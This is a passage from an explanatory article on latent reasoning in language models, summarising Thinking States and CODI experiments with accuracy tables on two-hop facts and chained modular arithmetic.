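A reasoning model's success also doesn't show that the underlying failure has gone. Working out an answer doesn't change GPT-5's weights, so it may fail again the next time it must answer without reasoning. A benchmark that always allows reasoning would miss this. This matters in practice because a model writing a long article can't stop to reason about every fact it might mention, and it may not notice which ones it has failed to recall. Reasoning could change the weights only if a developer used the model's conclusions, such as "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", as training data.

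### Thinking States

Another option is to train a model to carry out the steps internally. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had a model form its intermediate steps while it was still processing the question.

The model processes the question a few tokens at a time. After each group, a small extra module uses the network's state near the top layer to generate a short thought in ordinary words, or nothing if there is nothing to conclude yet. Another module compresses the thought into a set of vectors and adds them to the next group of tokens just after the first layer. In the "Imagine" question, the first module could generate "John Lennon" after the song title, and the remaining tokens would then carry his name through all the later layers. This solves the same problem as looping by returning a result from the top of the network to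 the bottom.

The researchers trained the modules on written reasoning, matching each step to the earliest point in the question where it can be inferred. During training, they fed the network the correct thoughts instead of its own, so it could process the whole question in parallel. They finetuned Qwen2.5 1.5B this way and compared it with the same model trained by other methods. In one of the two two-hop tests, finetuning included the single facts, while the other test used only facts the model already knew.

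| Method | Facts taught in finetuning | Facts already known |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 33.5% | 31.9% |
| Written reasoning | 54.8% | 43.1% |
| Thinking States | 54.9% | 43.1% |
| Coconut | 33.7% | 32.6% |
| iCoT | 28.8% | 36.3% |

Coconut and iCoT are earlier methods for reasoning without written steps. Coconut feeds the model's internal vectors back into it as input, while iCoT gradually removes the written steps during training.

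Thinking States matched written reasoning, but both were wrong about half the time, so we can't infer much about how such a method would do in a model that reasons well. Thinking States was also only about 1.2 times as fast as written reasoning. On school maths problems it scored 42.2%, compared with 60.5% for written reasoning. One reason is that the question often comes last, so the model has already calculated the wrong quantity when it reaches the question. Putting the question at the start as well as the end raised the score to 48.7%.

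The method also doesn't show that an ordinary network can combine facts in one pass. Its thoughts are still words, produced one at a time by an added module and fed back in. When Amos and colleagues took the thoughts from lower layers, so that fewer layers took part in the loop, accuracy on the maths problems fell by almost 20 points in the worst case. So it seems essential to return a result from high in the network to the bottom.

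### CODI

CODI, a method from 2025, replaces written reasoning steps with internal vectors. It trains one network in two roles. As the teacher, the network writes out its steps. As the student, it produces a fixed number of vectors instead, and training pushes the student's internal state just before the answer to match the teacher's. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) examined whether those vectors contain the steps.

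The task uses arithmetic because every intermediate value is known. The model multiplies the first number by the next, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50, then does the same with the result and each further number. For 3, 4 and 5, the first step gives 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and the second gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves 16. The task requires no stored facts, so it tests only whether a model can carry out steps in sequence.

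On two-step problems, a three-layer network with six internal vectors did form the intermediate value, 13 in this example, and used it. When the researchers replaced the first vector with one from a problem that had a different intermediate value, the network gave that other problem's answer in 80% of cases. With three steps, both intermediate values usually appeared. With four or more, the researchers could find only the last one or two, even in problems with 31 steps. They still could not find the full chain when they used up to 20 vectors or seven layers.

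The model could still get many long problems right because early numbers often stop affecting the answer. For instance, 3 × 10 and 8 × 10 both leave a remainder of 30 when divided by 50, so the rest of the calculation is the same for both. If the divisor is a prime number, such as 41, different values never merge in this way. The table shows accuracy on sequences of up to 32 numbers.

| Divisor | Written steps | No steps | CODI |
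|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 5.4% | 8.7% |
| 47 (prime) | 90.9% | 2.1% | 8.3% |
| 48 | 100% | 45.6% | 91.1% |
| 49 | 100% | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 25.8% | 44.0% |

CODI also did badly with 49, which isn't prime, but for which only multiples of 7 cause values to merge. This supports Liang and Pan's explanation that CODI copes with long problems mainly when it can forget the early steps. However, the point at which the full chain disappears isn't fixed. In a similar task with lookup tables instead of arithmetic, the model formed all the intermediate values in four-step problems.

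When the researchers dropped the training requirement to match the teacher's internal state, the model still formed the late intermediate values. Those values disappeared when they removed the teacher's written steps as well. Training on written steps therefore affected how the network calculated when it wrote nothing, but it did not teach this small model to carry out a long chain internally.
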